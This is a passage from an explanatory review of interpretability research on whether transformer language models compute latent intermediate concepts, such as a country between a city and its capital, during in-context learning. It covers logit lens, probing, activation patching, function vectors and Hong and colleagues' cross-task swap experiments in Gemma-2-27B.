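# Does In-Context Learning in Language Models Use Latent Intermediate Concepts?

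## What would count as using an intermediate concept?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (Hong et al., 2025) gives the example prompt "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," The correct continuation is "Beijing". The three city pairs are demonstrations, and Shanghai is the query, the final input for which the model has to supply the output. The prompt contains no instruction and names no country.

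To name the capital of the country Shanghai is in, most people would first think of China and then of Beijing. A language model might do something similar, first computing a value that stands for China and then using that value to produce Beijing. Or it might go from Shanghai to Beijing in one step. The two names often occur together in text, so a model that learned the association in training could answer correctly without using the concept of China.

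Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write tasks of this kind as g(f(x)). Here x is the city, f maps a city to its country, and g maps a country to its capital. The intermediate concept is f(x), which is China in this case. The model may compute f(x) and then apply g to it (the two-step hypothesis), or it may map x to g(f(x)) without computing f(x) (the direct-mapping hypothesis).

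Accuracy can't separate the two hypotheses, because both predict the answer Beijing. Testing more cities doesn't help much, since a model that has memorised the pair for Shanghai may well have memorised the pair for Mumbai. Asking the model which country Shanghai is in doesn't help either, because a correct reply shows that the fact is somewhere in the weights, but not whether the model uses it when the prompt asks for a capital. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that, across their tasks, the accuracy of Llama 3 (3B), a small open model from Meta, was only weakly related to how visible the intermediate concept was in its activations (r² = 0.22, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other).

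The distinction could still matter for behaviour. A model that works out the country separately can combine it with any other fact about countries, while a memorised link from Shanghai to Beijing helps with only one question. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the two-step route to generalise better for roughly this reason, though they did not test it. Direct links are also a real possibility, since *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models frequently bypass the intermediate value through direct associations between input and output.

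Both hypotheses could be true, since a model could use both routes at once and add the results. This makes some of the experiments below harder to interpret than they look.

### Two meanings of "latent concept"

"Latent" just means that the prompt doesn't spell the thing out, and the literature uses "latent concept" for two different things.

Another prompt from Hong and colleagues is "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", and its answer is 6. The task adds a hidden number, 4, to every input. The model has to infer this number from the demonstrations, and it is the same for every query. We can call it the task latent. In the city prompt, the task latent is the rule "give the capital of the country this city is in".

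Unlike the task latent, China can be inferred only from the query, because no demonstration contains any information about it. The task latent and the intermediate concept can also change independently. Replacing Shanghai with Nantes changes the intermediate concept to France but leaves the task latent the same. If the query is still Shanghai but the demonstrations become "Toronto, 1. Sydney, 61. Mumbai, 91.", the task latent changes, since the task is now to give telephone calling codes, while the intermediate concept is still China.

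The two are easy to confuse. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* says in its conference abstract that models "must infer latent concepts from demonstration examples". That description fits the number 4 well but doesn't fit China, although the abstract covers both kinds of task.

Showing that a model represents a task and showing that it computes an intermediate concept require separate evidence. Suppose someone finds a vector inside the model that encodes "city to capital" (usually called a function vector). The vector would look the same if the model held that rule as a single relation, without a separate step for the country. Conversely, a model might compute China every time it reads the word Shanghai, even without demonstrations. Finding China in the activations would then not be evidence of how the model represents the task.

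### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and the important fact about it is that layers add to it and don't overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update in one layer like this (leaving out a rescaling step):

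h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Under these equations, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the components have added so far. This is why researchers can talk about the contribution of a single component.

Attn is the attention module, which consists of many heads working in parallel. A head copies information from other token positions, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. MLP is the multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Barez and colleagues attribute much of the retrieval of stored facts to MLP blocks, and the movement of information between positions to attention.

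In the city prompt, the model predicts the answer from the last position, which holds the comma after Shanghai. Information about Shanghai can reach that position only through attention heads, so they are a natural place to look for a representation of China.

After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them. An "activation" is any vector the model computes along the way, such as the residual stream at some layer, the output of one head, or the output of one MLP block.

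### Reading activations

The simplest way to look for China is the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into logits, using the same conversion the model normally applies only at the end. The logits rank the whole vocabulary, so one can look up the rank of "China". Researchers usually report the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if "China" comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and 0.001 if it comes thousandth. If the model computes the answer in two steps, "China" should rise in the ranking at earlier layers than "Beijing" does.

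Khandelwal and Pavlick take the highest reciprocal rank over all the query's token positions at each layer. Because the lens scores single tokens, they represent each concept by its first token. They therefore have to drop cases where two concepts share a first token, such as "modern" and its Spanish translation "moderno", since a high score for one would also be a high score for the other.

The logit lens detects only what the model stores in the same format as its output words. The model could represent China in another format, so failing to find it with the lens is weak evidence that it is absent.

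Cosine similarity, which needs no vocabulary, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It is a good way to check whether an activation encodes Italy or only, say, Milan. One collects the output of a single head on many prompts and compares the vectors in pairs. If the vectors for prompts about Italian cities, universities and landmarks resemble each other and differ from the vectors for Spanish ones, the head's output depends much more on the country than on the particular place.

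A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. In our case it would take in the activation at the comma and output a country. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply the activation by a matrix, add a constant and pick the highest score. A more powerful probe gets more answers right, but its success is weaker evidence about the model because the probe may be computing the property itself. Shanghai's activation certainly identifies the city, so a flexible enough probe, trained on enough cities, could learn which country each city is in and output China even if the model had never computed the country. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in an activation from one that is merely computable from it.

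One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to the same inputs, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the two accuracies are close, success on the real labels is only weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Testing the probe on cities left out of its training data would also help.

### Changing activations

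All three methods leave the model's computation unchanged. To find out whether an activation affects the answer, one has to change the activation and see what happens to the answer.

Ablation is a crude test that overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks whether the model still gets the answer. The average is slightly better, since zero has no special meaning to the model. But a component may matter for many reasons. Ablating a head that helps the model recognise a list of pairs can stop it from answering "Beijing" even if that head has nothing to do with China.

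Activation patching replaces the activation with one the model computed on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which works as follows for the city prompt.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The normal prompt ends in "Shanghai," and the alternative prompt has the same demonstrations but ends in "Nantes," with the answer Paris.
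2. Run the model on the alternative prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the normal prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one attention head at the last position, with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the computation proceed, and see how far the output has moved from Beijing towards Paris.
5. Repeat for other components.

Patching reveals only components that treat the two prompts differently, however much the model relies on the others. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds the ones that handle language.

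The two prompts above differ in city, country and capital. If patching in an activation from the Nantes run pushes the output towards Paris, that activation might have encoded Nantes, France or Paris, and only France is the intermediate concept.

The model's redundancy causes a second problem. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish circuits that work like an AND gate, where every part has to be right, from circuits that work like an OR gate, where any one part is enough. Breaking one part of an OR gate has no visible effect because the other part still produces the answer, but restoring one part in a run that was otherwise going wrong has a large effect. A model that computed China and also had a direct link from Shanghai to Beijing would work like an OR gate, so it might still rank Beijing first after China was removed.

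Something like this happens in real models, where researchers have found backup heads that normally do little but take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A null result from an ablation is therefore hard to interpret. The same is true of amnesic probing, a gentler form of ablation that deletes from an activation only the direction a probe uses. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged performance afterwards doesn't establish that the model wasn't using the information.

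The last tool is steering, in which the experimenter adds a chosen vector, or a blend of two, instead of copying a whole activation from another run. A blend is (1 − β) times the first vector plus β times the second, with β between 0 and 1. Blending suits quantities that vary by degree. If one vector makes a model add 2 and another makes it add 6, an even blend should make it add 4, provided the model represents numbers along a line. That result would be informative about a task latent but not about intermediate concepts.

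### Scoring a swap

To say how far a patch has moved the output, one needs a number. Hong and colleagues use the logit difference D, the logit of the normal answer minus the logit of the alternative answer, which here means Beijing minus Paris. They average it over many prompts, with and without the patch, and compute

(D_norm − D_patched) / D_norm

where D_norm is the average without the patch and D_patched the average with it. The numbers in the following table are invented, and for simplicity they describe a single prompt. Assume that the logits of all other words stay where they were.

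| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of Beijing | Logit of Paris | D | Normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Patch A | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Patch B | 12 | 14 | −2 | 1.25 |
| Patch C | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0.75 |

For patch A, the score is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the difference. A score of 1 means it made the two answers equal, which is easy to misread as a complete swap. Paris overtakes Beijing only when the score is above 1, as with patch B. A negative score means the patch widened Beijing's lead.

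Patches A and C get the same score, but for different reasons. Patch A raises the logit for Paris, while patch C lowers it slightly and lowers the logit for Beijing much more. A patch that only damages the model can look like C, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can shift because one answer's logit rose or because the other's fell. Measuring the two logits separately shows which happened. Hong and colleagues also report the rank of the alternative answer before and after the patch, and damage alone is unlikely to produce a high rank afterwards.

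The formula above uses logits rather than probabilities, which are easier to grasp, because the same change to a logit can change a probability by very different amounts. By Heimersheim and Nanda's figures, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and the last token of the subject's name looked more important under probability than under logit difference. Counting how often the top answer flips has a different problem, because it misses every component that contributes without changing that answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a close relative of the formula above, the fractional logit difference decrease, and describes it as a better measure of how well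 a patch has worked than counting flips.

### Three levels of claim

"The model uses the concept of China" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that one can decode the concept, such as China, from the activations. The logit lens, cosine similarity and probes all support claims of this kind, but on their own they support nothing stronger, because an activation can hold information that no later layer uses. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate concept even after the model has retrieved it correctly.

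A stronger claim is that changing the concept changes the answer. Ablation, patching and steering can all support this claim, but they work by changing an activation, and the effect may not come from the part of it that encodes a concept such as China.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a different setting. Models read that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, answered multiple-choice questions, and then explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation still drew on the hint. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted almost perfectly which option the hint had named (R² of 0.95), and intervening along that direction had the largest effect in the study. But a control direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint,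 reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. A random direction matched only for its geometry would not have revealed this.

Eftekharizadeh proposes reporting the effect of an intervention minus that of a matched control that lacks the identity of the variable in question. For the city prompt, a reasonable control would be to patch in an activation from another Chinese city. If that affects the answer "Beijing" as much as an activation from Nantes does, the Nantes patch is not working through the country.

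The strongest of the three claims is that changing the concept changes the answer in the specific way a two-step computation predicts. Testing it requires a swap for which the two hypotheses predict different answers. The Nantes patch doesn't qualify, because both predict Paris. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by patching between different tasks. Suppose the alternative prompt pairs universities with calling codes and ends in EPFL, a Swiss university, so its answer is 41. The normal prompt is still the one about capitals, ending in Shanghai, which gives four answers to watch for.

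| Answer that gains from the patch | What the patched activation probably carried |
|---|---|
| Beijing (the original answer) | Nothing that sets the two prompts apart |
| 86, China's calling code | The request for a calling code |
| 41, Switzerland's calling code | The finished answer, or the country together with the request |
| Bern, Switzerland's capital | The country, separate from what the prompt asks about it |

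Bern appears in neither prompt and is not the right answer to either. The obvious way to get it is to combine Switzerland from one run with the request for a capital from the other, which should happen if the model computes a country and then looks up a fact about it. Hong and colleagues call Bern the "type-corrected" answer and score the patch by Bern's logit and rank, where an ordinary patching experiment would have used 41. Khandelwal and Pavlick use the same logic when they patch between tasks that share a first step but not a second, and they track all four answers.

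Patching and steering can reach this level, but only if the experimenter works out beforehand which answer a two-step computation would give. Ablation can't, because there is no particular answer to expect once the representation of Switzerland is deleted.

Even if the model answers Bern, the patched activation might have carried EPFL itself, which the later layers then mapped straight to Bern. That explanation is somewhat strained when the demonstrations in the normal prompt are all about cities and the patch comes from a university, but the answer alone doesn't rule it out. If cosine similarity shows that the activation is nearly the same for EPFL, Zurich and the Matterhorn, it is very unlikely to represent EPFL in particular. The first level of evidence is therefore still useful at the third, because the swap shows that the activation affects the answer in the right way, while the comparison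 across prompts helps establish what the activation represents.

A failed test at any level is weaker evidence than a successful one. When an intervention fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the route under test is "not established", because the model may carry the same information in another layer, in another format or through components the experiment did not patch. Barez and colleagues point out that even an experiment that identifies a real causal pathway can miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A swap that produces Bern is therefore good evidence that the model has a two-step route, but much weaker evidence that it has no other route.

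## What do one-step tasks show, and which tasks go further?

Early work on how models represent in-context tasks mostly used tasks with one obvious step, such as naming a country's capital. In October 2023, two groups independently reported that a single vector can replace all the demonstrations. If an experimenter inserts the vector into a prompt without demonstrations, the model often performs the task. Later research on intermediate concepts borrows much from these experiments, but the experiments concern the task latent and don't show how the model gets from the query to the answer.

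### One vector from a few demonstrations

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* whether a model compresses its demonstrations into a rule before applying it. In their example, the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and the answer is "Yellow". Forming the rule and applying it are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run, because attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query. They therefore used a separate run for each stage.

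1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →". Save the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector, and it can't contain anything about corn.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone. After layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector.
3. Let the remaining layers produce an answer. To choose L, try every layer on separate data and keep the best.

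Across 18 tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of normal in-context learning. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. With demonstrations of "next letter" and a vector for "to uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. So the later layers seem to rely mainly on the vector, even when they can attend to the demonstrations.

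Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that they no longer show any rule. Run the model on this spoiled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
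3. Do this for every head, average the effects over tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448.
4. For the task of interest, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

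On six representative tasks without demonstrations, the function vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 (70B). These figures cover only queries that the model could already answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The choice of heads matters a lot, since GPT-J reached only 9.5% when Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream at a layer.

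The function vector for mapping countries to capitals was one of the most effective, with 83% accuracy. It seems to do more than make capitals more likely. The logit lens decodes it into "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", but a vector optimised to match its top 100 words reached only 58%. For antonyms, the same substitution cut accuracy from 48% to 5%. The effect also disappears when the function vector is added in the late layers, so it seems to need later layers that can act on it. Todd and colleagues therefore describe it as triggering a procedure rather than performing the task.

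Later papers changed the method. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier methods failed on numerical regression, so in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* they learn a weight for each head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces the search over patches with a measure of how far each head's output differs from a predicted average.

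### How the vectors form, and what one vector can't express

Neither of the 2023 papers explained where the vectors come from. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on four kinds of regression problem. In each kind, a different set of 4 of the 16 input dimensions affected the output. Early in training, the model represented all four kinds alike and used one general method for them. Then the activations for one kind separated from the rest, and the model began to solve that kind with a method suited to it. The other three followed later. Patching in the average activation from the wrong kind sharply increased the errors, so the separation mattered for the output.

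However, when Han and colleagues mixed linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression, the model learned all three without forming clearly separate representations. They suggest that one algorithm solves all three. When they removed attention heads one at a time, the same heads mattered for each task, which supports this explanation. A model may not form a separate vector for a task that it can solve by a method it already uses.

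Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, this has a precise consequence. Let x* be the blended input and y* the blended output. The model's estimate of the task is then the matrix

W = y* x*ᵀ

which has rank one. Whatever query it receives, the output W applied to the query is a multiple of y*.

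Some tasks have to work in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". For one such pair we need Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y are then multiples of y*, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. A single vector could handle copying (y = x) or, roughly speaking, opposites (y = −x), but not two-way tasks in general.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B, which uses ordinary attention. With a task vector, the model scored 91% on lowercase to uppercase and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% on a mixture of the two, where normal prompting scored 100%. It could identify the right letter but not which case to use. The task vector still worked for copying (98%) and antonyms (73%). The proof doesn't apply directly to Llama, but the pattern of exceptions is specific enough that the account is probably at least partly right.

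A single task vector can also fail when the output is longer. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) had Llama-3-8B convert car advertisements into records with a colour, a city and a model name. Inserting one vector at the start left the average probability of the right colour at 0.02, the same as with no vector. Inserting a separate vector just before each field raised it to 0.61. So the model seems to hold the parts of this task in separate places. But these parts are independent and the model writes out each result, whereas in a chain the second step uses the first result, which is not written out.

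A vector can raise accuracy even when it triggers the wrong task. The LessWrong post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* describes vectors extracted from Llama-3.2-3B for the task "move k months forward". When the demonstrations used only September to December, the vectors still raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26. But 95% of the outputs were a month next to the query month, whatever k was, which is often close to right for small shifts. This was one model and one family of tasks, but it is a good reason to record which answer an intervention produces as well as whether accuracy goes up.

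### Why the vector leaves the question open

Han and colleagues use a standard formula for in-context learning that shows where the gap is. If D stands for the demonstrations, x for the query, y for the answer and z for the task latent, then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | D) dz

The model infers the task from the demonstrations, which is the factor p(z | D), and then applies it to the query, which is the factor p(y | x, z). Task vectors are evidence about how the model stores z. Whether it uses an intermediate concept depends on how it computes p(y | x, z). If b is the country, a two-step model would compute

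p(y | x, z) = Σ p(b | x, z) p(y | b, z), summed over b

A direct mapping skips the intermediate step b, but it can give the same probabilities as a mapping through b, from the same stored z. The rank-one argument can't distinguish the two either, because if one matrix maps cities to countries and another maps countries to capitals, their product is a single matrix that maps cities to capitals.

Another, more practical reason is that these methods are designed to remove everything that depends on the query, including the country. Hendel and colleagues use a dummy query for this purpose, and averaging over prompts about Shanghai, Nantes and Oshawa blurs China, France and Canada together. So one wouldn't expect to find an intermediate concept in a function vector even if the model used one every time.

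Todd and colleagues came closest to a two-step task when they added vectors. They gave GPT-J a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and wanted the capital of the last country. They took the vector for "copy the last item", added the one for "capital of the first item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The combined vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly for this task and 32% for ten ordinary demonstrations. This suggests that a task latent can have parts that can be recombined, although the same method scored only 7% for the antonym of the last item. But the intermediate value, France, is already in the prompt, so the model only has to select it.

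### Two-step questions, and shortcuts through them

Other work used questions that spell out both steps. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and calls "Imagine" the source, John Lennon the bridge, and Yoko Ono the target.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, collected 45,595 such prompts of 52 types and used them to test three sizes of Llama 2. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

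The test of the first step used the logit lens to score "Stevie" at the end of the song title, and compared the score with that for a different song, such as "Thriller". The right song gave the higher score in 71% of cases for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model, where chance is 50%. The test of the second step shifted the activation in the direction that raised the score for "Stevie". This moved the model's predictions closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60–65% of cases. Both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases for the 7B model, where chance is 25%.

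These numbers are modest, and they come from the best layer for each test. For the 7B model, the 71% comes from the last layer, where the score is just the probability that the model would write "Stevie" next. The second test checks only the direction of a tiny change, not its size. For up to 23% of the question types, though, both steps showed up far more consistently than on average. Yang and colleagues tested whether a two-step route exists, even if it isn't the main one, and the results support that weaker claim for some kinds of fact.

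A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), addresses a problem the first study left open. It distinguishes two ways to answer a two-step question without taking two steps. The source and the target may often appear together in training text, as Scarlett Johansson and the United States do. Or the wording may favour a popular answer regardless of the source, since "the country of" often precedes "United States".

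In an older dataset of questions about celebrities, the source and the answer occurred together in at least one document of a large public training corpus for 85% of the questions. For the 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. A correct answer to such a question is therefore poor evidence that a model took two steps, though it doesn't show that the model used a shortcut. One shared document is a weak criterion, and the figure was also 100% for rounded latitudes, which are small numbers that appear in all kinds of text.

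Their dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions whose source and target never appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped any question that a model could still answer with the source removed, such as when "the person" replaced Scarlett Johansson's name. They then measured how often a model answered the full question correctly when it could answer both halves. The best of 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored about 8%. On average, scores were about a third of those on a similar dataset without these precautions.

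The 8% is a little misleading because the bridge is a year in 96% of the questions, and the two models scored about 6% on those. When the bridge was a country, they scored 83% and 85%, although the dataset has only 166 such questions. These models were strong in 2024 but are old now, so the absolute scores matter less than the gap between countries and years. The gap suggests that a result about countries, which most in-context puzzles use, may not carry over to other kinds of intermediate concept.

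The cleanest result is a small one from OLMo 7B, whose public training data let the researchers check every text the model had seen. The model learned both facts for 110 two-step questions and, at some point in training, answered 13 of them correctly. In 12 of those 13, it learned the separate facts first and the combination afterwards, although the source and target had never appeared in the same training sequence.

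Neither study establishes what models do with demonstrations. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" names both relations, which indicates that there are two steps. It also contains a phrase that refers to Stevie Wonder, which gives the model an obvious place to identify him. "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," has no phrase that refers to China and doesn't indicate that the rule has two parts. A model could take two steps when the wording specifies them and still treat "city to capital" as one relation when it has to infer the rule.

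### What a discriminating task needs

Most of the requirements follow from the shortcomings of the tasks above. The bridge must not appear in the prompt, or the model can copy it, as with France in the list of countries. It shouldn't be guessable from the source's name either, so SOCRATES leaves out the University of Washington, whose name alone suggests the United States.

The model should also be able to do each step separately. If it can't recall which country Oshawa is in, a wrong answer on the combined task shows nothing about how it combines facts. Even models that can recall each fact separately often fail to combine them. This is called the compositionality gap, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces it through earlier work. It's best to check each step in a separate prompt, because *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that adding demonstrations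 of the single steps can substantially lower accuracy on the combined task.

The swap described earlier, which combines Switzerland from one prompt with a request for a capital from another, requires several kinds of source and target that share a bridge. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* uses cities, universities and landmarks as sources, and capitals and calling codes as targets. It covers more than 40 countries, with at least ten sources of each kind per country. With only one kind of source, an activation that encodes "a city in Italy" would look the same as one that encodes Italy.

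The words for source, bridge and target shouldn't overlap, since the logit lens can't tell Mexico from Mexico City.

The hardest requirement to meet is that training text shouldn't link the source directly to the target. It conflicts with the need for well-known facts, because people write about well-known things in every combination. Geography puzzles meet it poorly. Shanghai and Beijing constantly appear together, and in the celebrity dataset a model could use such a direct link on every question about capitals. Accuracy on these puzzles is therefore almost no evidence of two steps, and that evidence has to come from swaps between tasks.

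### Five families of tasks

No single task meets all of these requirements, so researchers have used several kinds. Of the five examples below, the first and last come from Hong and colleagues, and the middle three are simple illustrations.

| Family | Example | Unstated value | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step factual puzzles | "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," → Ottawa | Canada | Looking up a fact about a country from recalling a city–capital pair, if one swaps countries between tasks |
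| Word operations | "hot" → "frío" (the opposite, in Spanish) | "cold", or "caliente" (Spanish for "hot") | Two steps from one, and one order of steps from the other |
| Altered arithmetic | "1 + 1 = 3. 2 + 2 = 5. 3 + 3 =" → 7 | 6, the ordinary sum | Adding a new step to a familiar one from recalling an answer |
| Abstract symbol rules | "dog cup dog. sun key sun. pen hat" → pen | The role of each word in the pattern | A rule about roles from associations between particular words |
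| Numerical parameters | "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," → 6 | 4, the same for every query | A task latent on a continuous scale from a set of unrelated tasks |

The first and third families have nearly opposite strengths. Factual puzzles offer many sources and targets for each bridge, but training text often links those sources and targets directly. By contrast, few texts say that 3 + 3 = 7, so a model that answers 7 has almost certainly worked it out from the demonstrations. But any model would normally write 6 after "3 + 3 =", so finding 6 in the middle layers could mean that the model is about to add 1 to it, or only that the usual answer is hard to suppress.

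In word operations, the bridge isn't unique. A model could find the opposite and then translate it, or translate first and then find the opposite, so an experimenter who looks only for "cold" might miss a two-step computation. In the symbol tasks, the unstated value is a role, such as "the word that comes back". No word in the vocabulary stands for it, so the logit lens is of little use and the evidence has to come from patching.

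Numerical tasks such as "add k" have a task latent, the hidden k, but no intermediate concept. They suit experiments that blend vectors because numbers can vary continuously. Hong and colleagues train small models on "add k" and on points along circles of different radii.

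## Does swapping the intermediate concept change the answer as predicted?

Hong and colleagues made such swaps in Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, and the answer usually changed as a two-step computation would predict. Their paper, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, first appeared in 2025 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 with the same main findings. They write in the conference abstract that the model "successfully identifies the latent concept and does step-by-step concept composition".

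That sentence claims that the model works out the country and then uses it to find the answer. The experiments support the first part well, but they are weaker evidence for a separate second step, because a different mechanism that adds up independent contributions predicts nearly the same results.

### One swap, step by step

Every prompt has 20 demonstrations followed by a query. The six tasks pair three kinds of source (cities, universities and landmarks) with two kinds of target (capitals and calling codes). Hong and colleagues got their raw data from ChatGPT, then cleaned and extended the list by hand. They removed the city or region that ChatGPT had sometimes added to a landmark's name, so that a landmark prompt wouldn't also serve as a city prompt. They couldn't always do this for universities, since a name like "University of California, Berkeley" contains a city.

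As in the earlier example, the normal prompt asks for capitals and ends in Shanghai, and the alternative prompt asks for the calling codes of universities and ends in EPFL, which is in Switzerland.

1. Run the model on the alternative prompt, where the correct answer is 41. At the comma after EPFL, save the output of the attention heads.
2. Run it on the normal prompt without any change, and record the logits of Beijing and Bern. Beijing should come first. In Hong and colleagues' data, the answer that corresponds to Bern typically ranks in the hundreds or thousands at this stage.
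3. Run the normal prompt again, but overwrite the output of one pair of heads at the last comma with the saved output. The model still has 20 demonstrations that ask for capitals, and it gets nothing else from the alternative run.
4. Let the remaining layers respond. Measure how much of Beijing's lead over Bern has gone, and where Bern now ranks.
5. Repeat for other pairs of heads, and average over many prompts (at least 100 in each experiment).

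Hong and colleagues found that only a few of the model's roughly 1,500 attention heads had a large effect. The strongest pair was heads 30 and 31 in layer 24. Patching this pair alone put the predicted capital among the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time, and in first place over 40% of the time.

Scoring Bern is a stricter test than scoring 41, because a head that carries over only the finished answer would not raise Bern's rank. General damage to the model is also unlikely to raise one particular capital from a rank of a thousand into the top ten.

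The type-corrected measure also tends to miss components that use the country, though it is good at finding components that carry it. In the alternative run, a component that carries out the second step would already have combined Switzerland with the request for a calling code. Its output would hold 41, so patching it in couldn't raise the model's score for Bern.

In Hong and colleagues' illustration, the alternative prompt ends in "University of Tokyo" and the predicted answer is Tokyo, so a head that copied the last word of the name would produce the same result. Copying can't be the general explanation, though, because the swap also works when the activations come from cities and landmarks, whose names seldom include the capital.

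### The same swap between other tasks

Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten more combinations, always changing both the kind of source and the kind of target. They often also patched heads 22 and 23 in layer 35. The table gives the results with the clearest figures. The values between 59% and 69% follow from the percentiles they report.

| Activations from | Patched into | Layers patched | Predicted answer in top ten | Predicted answer first |
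|---|---|---|---|---|
| University → calling code | City → capital | 24 | at least 73% | over 40% |
| City → calling code | University → capital | 24 and 35 | about 64% | – |
| Landmark → calling code | University → capital | 24 and 35 | about 59% | – |
| City → calling code | Landmark → capital | 24 | about 66% | – |
| University → calling code | Landmark → capital | 24 | about 69% | – |
| City → capital | University → calling code | 24 and 35 | – | about 60% |
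| University → capital | City → calling code | 24 and 35 | – | about 50% (patch doubled) |

The effect is fairly even across combinations. If the layer-24 heads carried something specific to universities, such as a link from EPFL to facts about Swiss universities, the swap should work for some pairs of tasks and fail for others. The country is the obvious thing a city, a university and a landmark have in common.

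The last two rows are harder to interpret because Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so a score for one token can cover only the first digit of a calling code. Italy (39), Spain (34) and France (33) then have the same answer, and a place in the top ten would mean very little because there are only ten digits. A first-place rate of 60% is still much higher than random guessing among the digits would give, but the results for capitals are clearer.

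### What the heads respond to

To check that the patched heads carry the country rather than EPFL itself, Hong and colleagues compared the output of the layer-24 pair across 120 prompts, ten for each combination of two countries, the three kinds of source and the two kinds of target. They fixed only the query's country and chose the countries in the demonstrations at random.

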